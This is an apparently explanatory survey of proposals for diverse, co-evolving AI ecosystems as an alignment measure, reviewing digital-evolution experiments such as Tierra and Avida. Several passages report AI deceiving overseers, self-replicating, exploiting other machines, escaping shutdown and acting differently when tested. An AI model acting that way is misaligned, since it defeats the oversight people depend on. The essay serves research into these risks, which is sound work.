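# Ecosystems of diverse, co-evolving AI systems: how they would work and whether diversity helps survival

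## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

An AI ecosystem is a population of different AI systems that affect one another's success, with or without a central controller. The systems may compete for users and computing power, sell each other services, borrow each other's methods or watch each other for misbehaviour. A loose ecosystem already exists, because companies sell rival language models and programmers use them to build agents, which are programs that use a model to take actions over many steps. Some researchers and writers now recommend such a population as a safety measure. They think many kinds of AI, competing and cooperating somewhat as organisms do, would be safer than one kind that its makers try to perfect, because no single faulty or domineering system could then ruin everything.

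The recommendation is an answer to the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to act in line with human values and interests. Developers mostly work on alignment one system at a time, by training a model on human judgements of its answers, testing it, and correcting the faults they find. Supporters of an ecosystem either doubt that this can ever fully succeed or doubt that there will be one decisive system to correct, and the two doubts lead to different plans.

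### Who proposes it

The most developed plan comes from a group around Hector Zenil at King's College London, which includes the artificial-life researcher Olaf Witkowski. The group's paper, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026), starts from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. The group extends this result to AI and concludes that a system that can carry out any computation will sometimes behave in ways no overseer can predict, so nobody can guarantee its alignment.

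The researchers conclude that developers should take advantage of misalignment by deliberately having AI agents with different goals counterbalance one another, a policy they call managed misalignment. One agent might try to maximise good outcomes while others follow fixed rules, seek truth or look for novelty. The group expects this designed variety, "mirroring natural ecosystems", to lower the risk that any one system dominates, and it has tried the idea on language models that argue about ethics. No central program would direct the agents, because it would be another agent that nobody fully controls. According to King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), when one system turns harmful, others can counterbalance it.

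The theorem supports this plan less than it seems to. An undecidability result rules out a method that works for every possible program, but it leaves room for guarantees about particular programs, especially ones engineers have built to be checkable. A population of agents is also a computation, so the limit that applies to one general agent presumably applies to the population too, which would mean nobody could guarantee that the agents will hold each other in check. The group seems to accept this, since it promises only "some degree of soft controllability". The case for the ecosystem therefore has to rest on evidence, which a theorem about halting can't provide, that a mixed population behaves better in practice than a single carefully trained system.

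Matt Ridley, a British science writer, draws a similar hope from biology. He told a London conference that people should refer to AI as "them" instead of "it". According to the Rational Optimist Society's account of the speech, *Ridley: We're using the wrong pronouns for AI*, he argued that plenty of species, including viruses and great white sharks, already try to kill us, but none ever wins because its competitors keep it in check. He expects "a whole ecosystem of different species of AI" to work the same way. This is more a forecast than a proposal, since the safeguard would arise without anyone having to build it.

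In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023), David Brin, an astrophysicist and science-fiction novelist, proposes building a limited number of separate AI individuals of roughly equal strength. He complains that people picture AI as the property of a few giant firms and states, as a mass of programs that copy themselves across the internet, or as one all-absorbing Skynet. He likens these to feudalism, chaos and despotism, respectively. Under his proposal, each AI would keep a registered identity, a "soul kernel", in a particular piece of hardware, and customers or rival AIs could query it before doing business. An AI that exposed a rival's wrongdoing would earn memory or processing power, while one without a valid identity would find few willing to deal with it. Brin gives the policing to AIs because he thinks humans will soon be too slow for the job, and Brin (2024) compares the arrangement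 to the way people already use lawyers against each other. He admits that he does not know whether it would work.

The idea of an ecology is older than these plans. In *Ecology of Intelligence* (2019), the physicist Frank Wilczek expects humans and machines to coexist for a long time. Podcast notes on VoiceRank, apparently for an interview with the AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber, list "AI ecologies" among the topics and describe a monolithic superintelligence as unrealistic. *Hutter on Singularity*, on Overcoming Bias, quotes a 2012 passage in which the AI theorist Marcus Hutter also foresees a society of cooperating and competing agents. But in his version, humans lose control, and the agents that aim to acquire computing resources spread while the others perish.

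### Plants, animals and viruses in computing terms

Several of these writers borrow from biology. Ridley draws on predators and viruses, and Brin compares generative AI to an invasive species entering a naive ecosystem. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a November 2023 opinion essay in Scientific American, makes the broadest comparison, claiming that machines that act independently and upgrade their own designs would obey the same evolutionary laws as bacteria, animals and plants.

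In a biological food web, plants and other producers turn sunlight and minerals into food, consumers eat the producers or each other, and parasites live off a host and harm it. The resources of a computing ecosystem would be electricity, processor time, storage, data and the money that pays for them. A producer would be a system that brings in these resources, such as a model whose subscribers cover the cost of its servers, or a large openly released model that others can build on. A coding agent that sends all its requests to somebody else's model is a consumer, and so is a small model trained on a larger one's answers. Each system depends on a particular set of resources and conditions, which ecologists call a niche. An agent whose niche is one company's model stops working if the company withdraws that model.

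In this setting, a parasite is a replicator that harms another by using its resources or copying machinery. Computer viruses are the familiar example. Tierra, a digital evolution experiment of the early 1990s, produced short programs that reproduced by running their neighbours' copying code. Parasites don't need to be clever to exploit their hosts. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which is very simple yet manipulates and exploits mammals.

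The comparison is loose in ways that matter for safety. Predation helps keep animal numbers down, but it has only a weak counterpart among AI systems. An agent that queries a model doesn't consume it as a wolf consumes a deer, and another copy of the model costs little money. AI systems do compete for processor time and customers' budgets, but this limits them more as competition limits firms in a market than as nature limits sharks. It is also unclear what counts as one organism. A single set of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves, can run as thousands of separate agents at once, so apparent rivals may all belong to one "species", or in a sense be a single individual. At present, the whole ecosystem also depends on people, who pay for the electricity.

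Humans are an exception to Ridley's generalisation. They spread to every continent, drove many large animals to extinction and met no rival that could stop them. The mutual restraint he describes holds best among species that have evolved together for a long time. Brin's invasive species is the better model for a newcomer. For example, the balance of nature did not protect island birds when rats first arrived.

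### What natural selection requires

The comparison so far concerns who depends on whom for resources. Saying that AI systems evolve is a further claim. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* gives the standard view that any replicating system undergoes natural selection if heritable variants can arise in it that differ in how well they replicate. Natural selection therefore requires copying, variation, heredity and differences in success, but it does not require a system to be alive or intelligent.

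Today's models easily meet the condition of copying, because anyone who downloads an openly released model makes an exact duplicate, but a person nearly always does the copying. Self-replication requires the system itself to make a working copy that can copy itself in turn. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite work in which AI systems did this without explicit prompting, or by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. *Some Thoughts on AI* argues that computers cannot evolve into successors to humans unless they replicate completely without human help and keep getting better at it. This is too strict as a condition for evolution, since viruses evolve very fast without building any of the cellular machinery that copies them. But it is a fair condition for outliving humans, because a program that depends on human-built chips and power stations can evolve, and even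 do great damage, but still needs people to keep them running.

Variation comes partly from ordinary development and partly from automated search. Promptbreeder, one of the examples in The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, uses a language model to rewrite the instructions given to a language model. It scores the rewritten versions on a set of problems and keeps the better ones for another round. Unlike biological mutations, these changes are partly guesses informed by the text the model was trained on.

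Fine-tuning provides a form of heredity. A developer trains an existing model further on a narrower set of examples, and the new model starts from the parent's weights and keeps most of its abilities and many of its flaws. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) list prompts, memories, tools, code and policies as other things that can be inherited. They describe a system called Continual Harness, in which an agent refines its own prompt, skills and memory during a single continuous run. These changes persist, but they are inherited only if someone starts a second agent from the refined state. The system doesn't have to copy itself for heredity to occur. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023) imagines people transferring algorithms from a parent's AI device to their child's,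 and argues that this custom would be enough.

Differences in success are easy to find. Developers build on models that do well on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and retire the ones that do badly. But the differences must also be heritable, or selection has nothing to work with. Animal breeders have a formula for this:

R = h² × S

S is how far the chosen parents exceed their generation's average on some trait, h² is the heritable share of the variation in that trait, and R is the gain in the next generation's average. If operators copy only the agents that score 10 points above average, and half of the variation in scores is inherited, the next generation gains 5 points. If the variation is all luck, it gains nothing. Copying files exactly should make h² high for any trait that depends on the weights, but it doesn't make an AI product's popularity heritable if that popularity comes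 from its price or its seller's marketing.

Today's AI therefore meets all four conditions in some form, with people doing most of the work at each step. Rana and Singh think regulators should ask both how capable a model is and whether the system around it can become a lineage, meaning a line of copies and modified copies descended from one AI system or program. They add another condition, which is access to an environment such as cloud computers or a web browser, through which the system could obtain what it needs to continue.

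### Breeders and open environments

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published the paper that Rana and Singh answer. They use the term evolvable AI for systems whose components, learning rules or conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. Their abstract, which The Living Library reprints, distinguishes two ways this could happen. In the breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control which systems reproduce, much as farmers do with cattle. In the ecosystem scenario, selection happens in an open environment and humans gradually lose control over copying, so the systems that are best at replicating spread, regardless of what else they do well.

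*Getting Back to Nature*, a review of animals and plants that have gone wild again, notes that domestication is not always a one-way process, so breeders can lose control. The HUN-REN Centre, where Szathmáry works, adds a reason to think AI would be harder to control than livestock. Farmers have bred for traits such as milk production and docility, which don't make animals better at escaping, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which makes a system better able to deceive the people who control it. Müller and colleagues add that deception gives a system leverage over people, which it can use to gain new abilities, and that one of these may be the ability to replicate with heritable variation. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), agrees that evolutionary thinking belongs in the debate but believes that people still control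 the breeding of today's AI and will not lose that control soon.

An AI ecosystem is any population of different AI systems that affect one another. Unlike the ecosystem scenario, it can exist entirely under breeders. Supporters of diversity differ a good deal on how much control people would have. In the plan from Zenil's group, people write the agents' objectives, the agents influence each other, and none of them has to reproduce. Brin would let rival AIs win resources from each other but restrict copying, and in a later post lists AIs that copy themselves "with abandon" among the outcomes that end badly. Only Ridley's wild population, with nobody in charge, comes close to the ecosystem scenario. Ridley relies on unsupervised competition for safety, but Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see it as the main danger. They expect selfish replication in the ecosystem scenario to lead reliably to cheating,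 parasitism, deception and manipulation, even among very simple systems.

### Whose survival

Supporters of an AI ecosystem may hope for the survival of humans, the AI population, or intelligence or life in general. Life has lasted more than three billion years, but nearly all the species that ever lived are extinct, so biology is much more reassuring about life in general than about any given species.

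The Scientific American essay contains a good example of how an AI population can do very well while people are harmed. In it, AI systems run two future states where humans no longer contribute much to the economy. One state devotes itself to its people's pleasures. The other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology, grows stronger, perhaps takes over its neighbour, and may eventually dispense with its humans altogether. The competition harms the people, and a third or fourth competing state would not obviously help them. They would have been better off if the indulgent state had been the only one.

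The same essay argues, more hopefully, that new ways of living do not abolish all the old ones. Bacteria persisted after animals and plants evolved, and some moved into animals' guts. Machines do not need oxygen or organic food, so a human niche might persist too. This might be right, but bacteria are an optimistic comparison for a large, slow-breeding animal that needs a great deal of land. The HUN-REN Centre argues instead that AI systems and humanity share resources, and that an efficient self-replicator will sooner or later divert some that people cannot live without.

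Schmidhuber separates the survival of intelligence from the survival of humans better than most. In remarks from November 2024 (*A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*), he treats the arrival of AIs with their own goals as a turning point in the history of the universe, the flash in which "biology became AI". That story is about intelligence, and it could end well without humans or diversity, since one system that spread through the galaxy would preserve intelligence as well as a thousand would. He gave a separate argument for human survival in a 2017 interview with BCG. He said that beings mostly take an interest in others like themselves, so superintelligent AIs will mostly care about each other and will leave people alone, as people leave ants alone. Ants are still plentiful, but people's lack of interest doesn't always protect them, since builders who pour a foundation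 kill the ants underneath it.

An argument for human survival can also be an argument against the survival of the AI population. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want humans to keep "absolute and complete" central control over the reproduction of AI systems. They aim to protect people by preventing any AI population from having an independent future.

Zenil's group wants to protect humans, which takes more than rivalry between AI agents. Agents that check one another may prevent any one of them from dominating, but they could all still be indifferent to people. The group's earlier preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), addresses this by having misaligned agents team up with the agents most aligned to human interests. For that to work, some agents must already favor human interests, the others must have a reason to join them, and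 the resulting coalition must be strong enough to win.

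## Self-replicating programs and the parasites they produce

Since about 1990, researchers have let short programs copy themselves, with errors, in a computer memory too small to hold all the copies. This work is part of artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software and other media, and is probably the most direct evidence on whether an ecosystem of software can assemble itself. Most of the programs are well under a hundred instructions long, and few can do anything except copy themselves.

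### How Tierra works

The best-known experiment is Tierra. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, the ecologist Thomas Ray (1991) describes it as a world where processor time replaces energy and memory replaces living space. The memory holds 60,000 instructions. Ray started each run with one hand-written program of 80 instructions, called the ancestor, that only copies itself.

Each program in Tierra has its own simulated processor and runs in short turns. A program can write only to its own block of memory and to a second block that it obtains for its offspring. But it can read and execute code anywhere in memory, and most of the interesting behavior in Tierra results from this.

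To reproduce, the ancestor finds its own beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and requests a free block of memory that size. It copies itself into the block one instruction at a time and then divides, and the copy gets its own processor. The ancestor finds places in memory by pattern instead of by numbered address. The patterns are made of two kinds of blank instruction, 0 and 1, and a jump followed by 0-0-1-1 sends the processor to the nearest complementary pattern, 1-1-0-0. Ray took this idea from molecular biology, where molecules with complementary shapes bind to each other.

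Programs in Tierra vary because the system introduces errors. It flips about one random bit in memory for every 10,000 instructions the programs execute, and about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions they copy. It also occasionally executes an instruction slightly wrongly. When memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, and certain errors move a program up, so the reaper removes badly faulty programs early and sound ones mostly in order of age. Programs that leave more copies become more common, without anyone scoring them.

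Ray ran Tierra on a simulated computer partly for safety. He warned that programs evolving in the machine code of real computers might become viruses that are hard to eradicate because their code keeps changing. Inside Tierra, the programs are only data. He also thought ordinary machine code was too brittle to evolve, since almost any random change breaks it, so he designed a language of 32 instructions that tolerates such changes better.

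### Parasites, resistant hosts and cheats

Ray pieced together the following history from several runs and from tests in which he ran chosen programs together. Each run starts in much the same way. After about 400,000 executed instructions, the ancestor's roughly 375 descendants fill the memory, and the reaper starts operating.

Parasites typically appear within the first few million instructions, and a single flipped bit can produce one. Flipping a bit in instruction 42 of the ancestor turns the pattern that marks the start of its copying routine into the pattern that marks the program's end. A program with this mutation measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only that much, so its offspring, the parasite, has no copying routine and cannot reproduce alone. But the parasite's search for the missing routine continues into neighbouring memory, usually for up to 200 to 400 instructions.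 Ray explains that if the search reaches an intact ancestor, the parasite's processor runs the ancestor's copying code.

This does not harm the host directly. The host loses no processor time and suffers only because the parasite has less code to copy and so competes better for memory. Parasites also limit their own numbers. When they crowd out their hosts, their searches for host code fail, the failures move them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recover. The two populations then rise and fall in cycles like those of predators and prey.

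Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasite. When Ray placed one 45-instruction parasite between two of them, it reproduced a little and then died out, whereas the same parasite coexisted indefinitely with the ancestor. Populations of these resistant hosts kept parasites out for long periods, but parasites of 51 instructions occasionally invaded. The one Ray tested was a direct descendant of the 45-instruction parasite, with seven instructions of unknown origin in place of one. Fourteen other 51-instruction parasites could not invade, so something in the new parasite's code, not its length, allowed it to succeed.

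Hyperparasites exploit parasites. The one Ray describes is 80 instructions long, like the ancestor, but differs from it in 19 of them. When a parasite runs the hyperparasite's copying routine, the routine never returns control and instead loads the parasite's processor with the hyperparasite's location and length. From then on, that processor makes hyperparasites. Unlike the original parasites, hyperparasites take processor time from their victims, and they drove the parasites to extinction.

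The survivors were close relatives, and programs of 61 instructions evolved among them that could reproduce only beside others of their kind. These programs saved space by using shorter patterns, but they needed a neighbour to receive a jump and pass it on. Cheats of 27 instructions then evolved, which sat between two cooperating neighbours and captured the processor as control passed from one to the other. The smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and copied itself almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger. Ray told the magazine he "had no idea" that so many types would appear.

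Most of the successful newcomers were shorter than the ancestor, and several had lost the ability to replicate on their own, so the programs were not becoming steadily more sophisticated. The settings encouraged this, because Ray studied the ecology in detail only in runs that favoured small programs. When he made processor time proportional to length, programs stayed at around 80 instructions for a long time and then abruptly gave way to ones of 400 to 800. Tierra also eventually stops producing real novelty, as later systems of this kind tend to.

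One of Ray's tests addresses whether antagonists preserve diversity. He switched mutation off and put hosts of 20 different lengths together. After 30 million instructions, only the eight shortest remained. When he added one type of parasite to the same starting community, 16 lengths, including the parasite's, survived a slightly longer run. Ecologists know of similar cases in which an enemy keeps the strongest competitor from crowding out the rest. The result is encouraging for supporters of an AI ecosystem, but Ray reports only one community of each kind, and five of the 20 hosts disappeared even with the parasite present.

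Whole communities could also die. In two long runs, programs grew about tenfold while the mutation rate stayed the same. Ray suspects these communities died because hardly any program could still copy itself accurately. A third community died when he raised the mutation rate sharply. Having many kinds of program did not help when one condition became intolerable for all of them.

### Avida and its parasites

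Avida, a later system begun in 1993, also starts from a hand-written ancestor, but each program runs in its own protected memory. A program that loses its copying routine cannot use a neighbour's, so the kind of parasite that appeared readily in Tierra cannot reproduce.

Experimenters can also reward Avida's programs for performing logical operations, such as AND or NOT, on binary numbers they read in. A program that outputs the correct result gets more processor time, and so copies itself faster. Programs get more processor time for harder operations. Avida is therefore a small version of the breeder scenario in one respect, because people decide which abilities to reward, even though the programs copy themselves, while Tierra is closer to the ecosystem scenario.

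Parasites appear in Avida only if experimenters allow them, as Zaman and colleagues did in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014). Their parasites stole processor time from hosts, but could infect only hosts that performed at least one of the same logical operations. A host could therefore escape by switching to operations that the parasites did not perform. The parasite population kept the ability to infect earlier types of host, so hosts could not escape for long by returning to the old, simple operations. Hosts that evolved with parasites came to perform more complex operations than hosts that evolved without them, and were better able to evolve further.

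Parasites can drive hosts towards complex functions, but this result depended heavily on the infection rule. Zaman and colleagues built a world where hosts escaped parasites by performing harder functions. In Tierra, the host that resisted parasites was one instruction shorter than the ancestor, and the programs that took over after the parasites disappeared were shorter still. Antagonism favours whatever traits help a population's members survive it, whether or not people value those traits.

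Programmers who wanted to see evolution wrote the ancestors in both systems, and perhaps only carefully written replicators can evolve. LaBar, Adami and Hintze tested this in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) by generating 3 billion random Avida programs, a billion each of 8, 15 and 30 instructions. They counted a program as a replicator only if its offspring could also reproduce, and found 6, 58 and 106 at the three lengths, or 170 in all. Avida's language has 26 instructions, so there are 26¹⁵, or about 1.7 × 10²¹, possible programs of length 15. If 58 in a billion are replicators, there are roughly 100 trillion replicators of that length.

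LaBar and colleagues then let each replicator evolve for 1,000 generations. Most more than doubled their fitness, which in this test meant copying speed, but about 3% did not, and the researchers call these evolutionarily sterile. In longer runs with rewards for logic, all 58 replicators of length 15 evolved at least one new ability in at least one of ten populations. The hand-written ancestor did worst of all, evolving a new ability in only one population out of ten, so careful design evidently isn't what makes these programs evolvable.

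Randomly generated replicators differ in what they can evolve into, partly because of how they copy themselves. In *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2016) re-examined a billion programs of length 15, this time requiring offspring to keep the same length. They found 75 replicators, of which only 22 copied themselves exactly. The other 53 always produced altered offspring, but their descendants eventually became exact copiers. Nearly all the replicators used one of two copying methods. Those using one method evolved faster copying more readily, while those using the other were better at acquiring new abilities.

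### Replication without a designed ancestor

Replicators can also arise in a system that nobody seeded with one. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) traces the idea to Barricelli, whose self-replicating structures formed from simple interacting elements, and to Pargellis's 1996 Amoeba system.

In *Computational Life*, the best-known recent version, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a "soup" with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions in a very simple language, including ones that copy a single byte from one place to another. In each round, the computer pairs strings at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the result as one program that can overwrite itself, and cuts it in two again. Although nothing rewards replication, a replicator took over the soup within 16,000 rounds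 in 40% of runs. The group detected takeovers by compressing the soup, since many copies of one string compress far more than random bytes do.

Takeovers were about as common when the group turned random mutation off. Only three in 1,000 runs had a takeover when the soup ran for just 128 rounds, so lucky starting strings could not explain most takeovers. The group concluded that replicators come mainly from programs rewriting themselves and each other.

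A later paper, *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the first, undermines this conclusion. It introduced a test for whether an individual string replicates, which separates a replicator's first appearance from its takeover. When programs interacted, the first replicator appeared after about 5 million programs had been tested. Drawing strings completely at random took about 29 million. When half the bytes on average were instructions, random drawing took only 450,000, about a tenth as many as interaction. Interaction was still necessary for a takeover, because a string that never meets another cannot overwrite it.

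In some languages, replicators may be unable to arise by themselves. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. The shortest replicator they wrote by hand took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language. None arose by itself in billions of executions, though a replicator they planted would often take over. They suspect that the length of the shortest possible replicator strongly affects whether one arises, but is probably not the only factor.

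### Niches and tests in a digital soup

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, added a task to such a soup. They used 524,288 random 32-byte programs, written in the machine code of a simulated Z80, an old 8-bit processor. They divided the programs among 32 grids, which they call niches, and gave each niche its own polynomial. In every round, each program had to compute its niche's polynomial for three random inputs. Passing raised its chance of being chosen to interact from 30% to as much as 100%, with a deduction for slow calculation. Even then, a program spread only if its own code copied it over its partner.

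Replication and correct calculation both evolved from random bytes. The early replicators used all 32 bytes for copying and displaced programs that could calculate, so the number of solved tasks fell. Later replicators used a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, so they needed only a few bytes for copying and could use the rest for calculation. The number of solved tasks then rose again. These later replicators were also more robust to mutation, so they took over even when the researchers stopped rewarding calculation, though more slowly.

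Dividing the population into niches greatly helped it solve harder tasks. Programs normally interacted with neighbours, but 5% of the time they interacted with a partner from anywhere in the population, which let partial solutions spread between niches. When Cicala and colleagues cut these links, no niche solved anything harder than a linear polynomial. Raising the rate to 50% also hurt performance on the harder tasks. They then gave the entire population one task at a time, which meant 32 times as many programs per task. These runs solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the simplest, because programs could no longer build on solutions to easier polynomials from other niches.

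This is good evidence that separate but loosely connected populations can find things that one large population misses, but it doesn't support letting systems copy themselves. In a comparison experiment, Cicala and colleagues replaced self-replication with a built-in procedure that copied programs exactly. The stepping stones still appeared, and the population solved more of the hard tasks than it had with self-replication. Evolved replication produced more varied routes to the same solutions, but the benefit of the niches did not depend on it. Someone who wants that benefit for AI could therefore keep all copying under human control.

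Most programs that adapted to the penalty for slow calculation evolved to stop as soon as they had the answer. In a minority of runs, however, programs evolved to halt early only when a particular register in the simulated processor was not zero. That register held the test input and always contained zero during ordinary interactions, so these programs behaved differently during the test. Selection produced this test-specific behaviour in 32-byte programs that cannot plan or intend to deceive, which should concern anyone who proposes to select AI systems by their test results.

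### Different code, same behaviour

Diversity can mean variety in what systems do or in what they are made of. *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* (Jain, Reimers and Nichele, 2026) separates the two in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that update according to their neighbours' states. Each living cell has its own neural network of 44 numbers, which determines its visible state. Occasionally, a cell copies a living neighbour's network, with random changes to some of the weights.

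When each weight had a 2% chance of changing during copying, several visible types coexisted but there were few distinct networks. At 80%, the grid had many distinct networks, but one visible type dominated. Jain and colleagues think accumulated changes push the networks to the extremes of their output range, where very different weights give the same result, but they have not tested this. They showed the trade-off between visible diversity and network diversity only in small grids over 300 generations. They describe the process as drift, with no selection except for staying alive, and use "species" only as a label for a type.

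The distinction is still useful for AI, because a hundred models with different weights might all respond to some request in the same harmful way. Counting the models would make that population look safer than it is. If diversity is supposed to stop one failure from affecting every system, the systems need to behave differently in the situation that causes the failure.

### From small programs to large models

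Parasites, resistant hosts and cheats appeared in Tierra even though Ray did not write them in, and this is the strongest result in this field. It fits what Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect of even very simple replicators.

But the rules of a system determine which roles its programs can take. Parasites flourished in Tierra because any program could run any other's code, while in Avida they needed an experimenter's help. An AI ecosystem would come closest to Tierra's open memory if its agents could freely run each other's tools and models. Limiting agents to exchanging messages would block that route, though messages can carry other kinds of exploitation. The people who set up an AI ecosystem would therefore have some influence over which parasites emerge, at least while they control the access rules.

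We can learn much less from the experiments about speed. Tierra's ancestor needs 839 executed instructions for its first copy, and Cicala's group ran its soup for a million rounds. A new large language model takes months to train, so its weights will not go through a million generations of trial and error. An agent's prompts and stored memories can change much faster, and the changes are partly informed guesses rather than random bit flips. This could make AI evolve far more quickly per generation than anything in Tierra, but we can't tell how much more quickly from experiments with random mutations.

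Tierra and Avida are better guides to large models than the work on random soups, because they begin with a working program that someone built. The work on random soups studies how replication starts from nothing, and nobody expects a model with billions of weights to assemble itself by chance.

These worlds contain no people, and the programs can harm only each other. Ray's parasite test therefore shows more kinds of program surviving, but it doesn't test whether bystanders would be safe. Tierra also gives every program processor time from birth. No program has to pay for that time, hide from an administrator or find another computer when someone switches off the one it runs on. An AI lineage outside human control would have to do all three before it could evolve as freely as an 80-instruction program does in Tierra.

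## How evolution is kept from settling down

Most systems of evolving software, like Tierra, eventually settle on designs that work. A population with only a few designs has few alternatives when conditions change, so supporters of an AI ecosystem need open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new and more complex forms. The living world is the usual example. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate of about a trillion species of microbe alone, and as far as anyone knows, the processes that produced them still operate.

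### Two tests for open-endedness

It is hard to test whether a system keeps producing new forms, because any random process produces things nobody has seen before. Packard and colleagues describe a simple program that generates different entities indefinitely, though they are all statistically much the same. They think only interesting novelty should count, but admit that "interesting" is subjective. They report that a workshop on the subject found no single test, since a system can be open-ended in several ways. It might keep producing new kinds of entity, become better at evolving, or go through major transitions, in which independent replicators become parts of a larger one, as cells did in animals.

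Mark Bedau, a philosopher, and Norman Packard, a physicist, had proposed in the early 1990s to settle the matter by counting. Their activity statistics give every component of an evolving system, such as a gene or a type of program, a counter that goes up by one at each time step when the component is present. Useless components tend to disappear, so a high count suggests that selection is keeping a component for a reason. But some components last by luck. To find out how far luck can carry one, the experimenter runs a "neutral shadow", a copy of the system with the same numbers of births and deaths, in which chance decides who reproduces and who dies. If no counter in the shadow ever passes 200, a component that passes 200 in the real run counts as an adaptation. The rate of new adaptations is then

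A_new = (components passing the threshold in this time step) / (components present)

When A_new stays above zero, evolution is bounded if the number of components and their average count both level off, and unbounded if either keeps growing. In the late 1990s, Bedau, Packard and their colleagues classified evolution in the fossil record as unbounded, but not evolution in the artificial worlds they compared with it.

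Geb, Alastair Channon's world of creatures with evolving neural networks, later passed the test, but it also shows that a system can pass even if enlarging it adds little complexity. Packard and colleagues report that the complexity of Geb's most complex individuals grows only with the logarithm of the world's size and of the number of neurons allowed, so each doubling of both adds the same small amount. They also point out that the test requires someone to decide in advance what counts as a component, while an open-ended system may produce kinds of thing that nobody thought to count.

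Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, put an observer in place of the shadow. The observer sees a system's products one after another and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting product T after studying the first t products, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with

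E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

It is learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

A system is open-ended for an observer if its products grow ever harder to predict once the observer stops studying it (novelty), but studying it for longer makes any given product easier to predict (learnability). A television showing random noise lacks novelty, because once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise, nothing remains to learn. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, it lacks learnability, because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

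Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. It may be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which cannot learn from the designs, or for an alien who already knows all about aircraft. They also conclude that a language model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended, because an observer able to model the dataset would eventually find nothing new in the output.

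Neither test guarantees diversity at any one time. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as open-ended because during training it kept finding strategies that beat even people who had learned from its earlier ones. But the training produced successive versions of one player, and each made the last obsolete. A system can also pass Bedau and Packard's test with a constant number of components, so long as the average count per component keeps rising. Anyone who wants a diverse AI ecosystem therefore has to make diversity a separate requirement.

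### Why most runs stall

Evolution probably settles down most often because it runs short of problems. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) observes that an agent learns nothing more from a fixed challenge it can already meet, and very little from one far beyond its abilities. Avida, for example, rewards a fixed list of logical operations, and programs that perform them all have no further reward to evolve towards. Even a very long list runs out. AdA, an agent discussed by Hughes and colleagues, trains in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants, but its novelty began to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to limits on both the richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network, so more tasks would not have been enough without a larger network.

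Selection can also stall evolution while plenty of problems remain unsolved. If only the best programs reproduce, the population soon consists of their close relatives. Every small change to these programs may make them worse, even though a much better but very different design exists. The usual example is a robot in a maze, scored by how close it is to the exit. A robot in a dead end beside the exit must first move away from the exit to reach it, but selection eliminates robots that do this.

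### Rewarding difference

Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed around 2008, drops the score altogether. It rewards each candidate for behaving unlike the others. The experimenter chooses how to describe behaviour (for the maze robot, the place where it ends up) and calculates

novelty(x) = average distance from x to its k nearest neighbours

The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of past candidates. With k = 2, a robot that stops 1 metre and 3 metres from its nearest neighbours scores the average, 2. One that stops 8 and 10 metres from its neighbours scores 9, even if it is further from the exit. Once several robots have stopped in a dead end, stopping there scores low, so the search spreads through the maze and eventually reaches the exit. In Lehman and Stanley's hardest maze, novelty search nearly always reached the exit, while a search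 that rewarded closeness to the exit rarely did.

Novelty search preserves diverse behaviour, even when that behaviour is useless. This works in a maze because the walls leave few places to go. But most programs do nothing of value, so a search for unusual ones can keep finding bad programs forever.

MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015, reintroduces the score but makes candidates compete only with others of their own kind. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, use it to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other in a shared memory. They sort the programs into a grid by the number of threads (parallel processes) a program starts and the amount of memory it covers. Each cell of the grid holds at most one program. After filling some cells with random programs, the algorithm repeats four steps:

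1. Pick a program at random from the grid.
2. Alter it to make an offspring.
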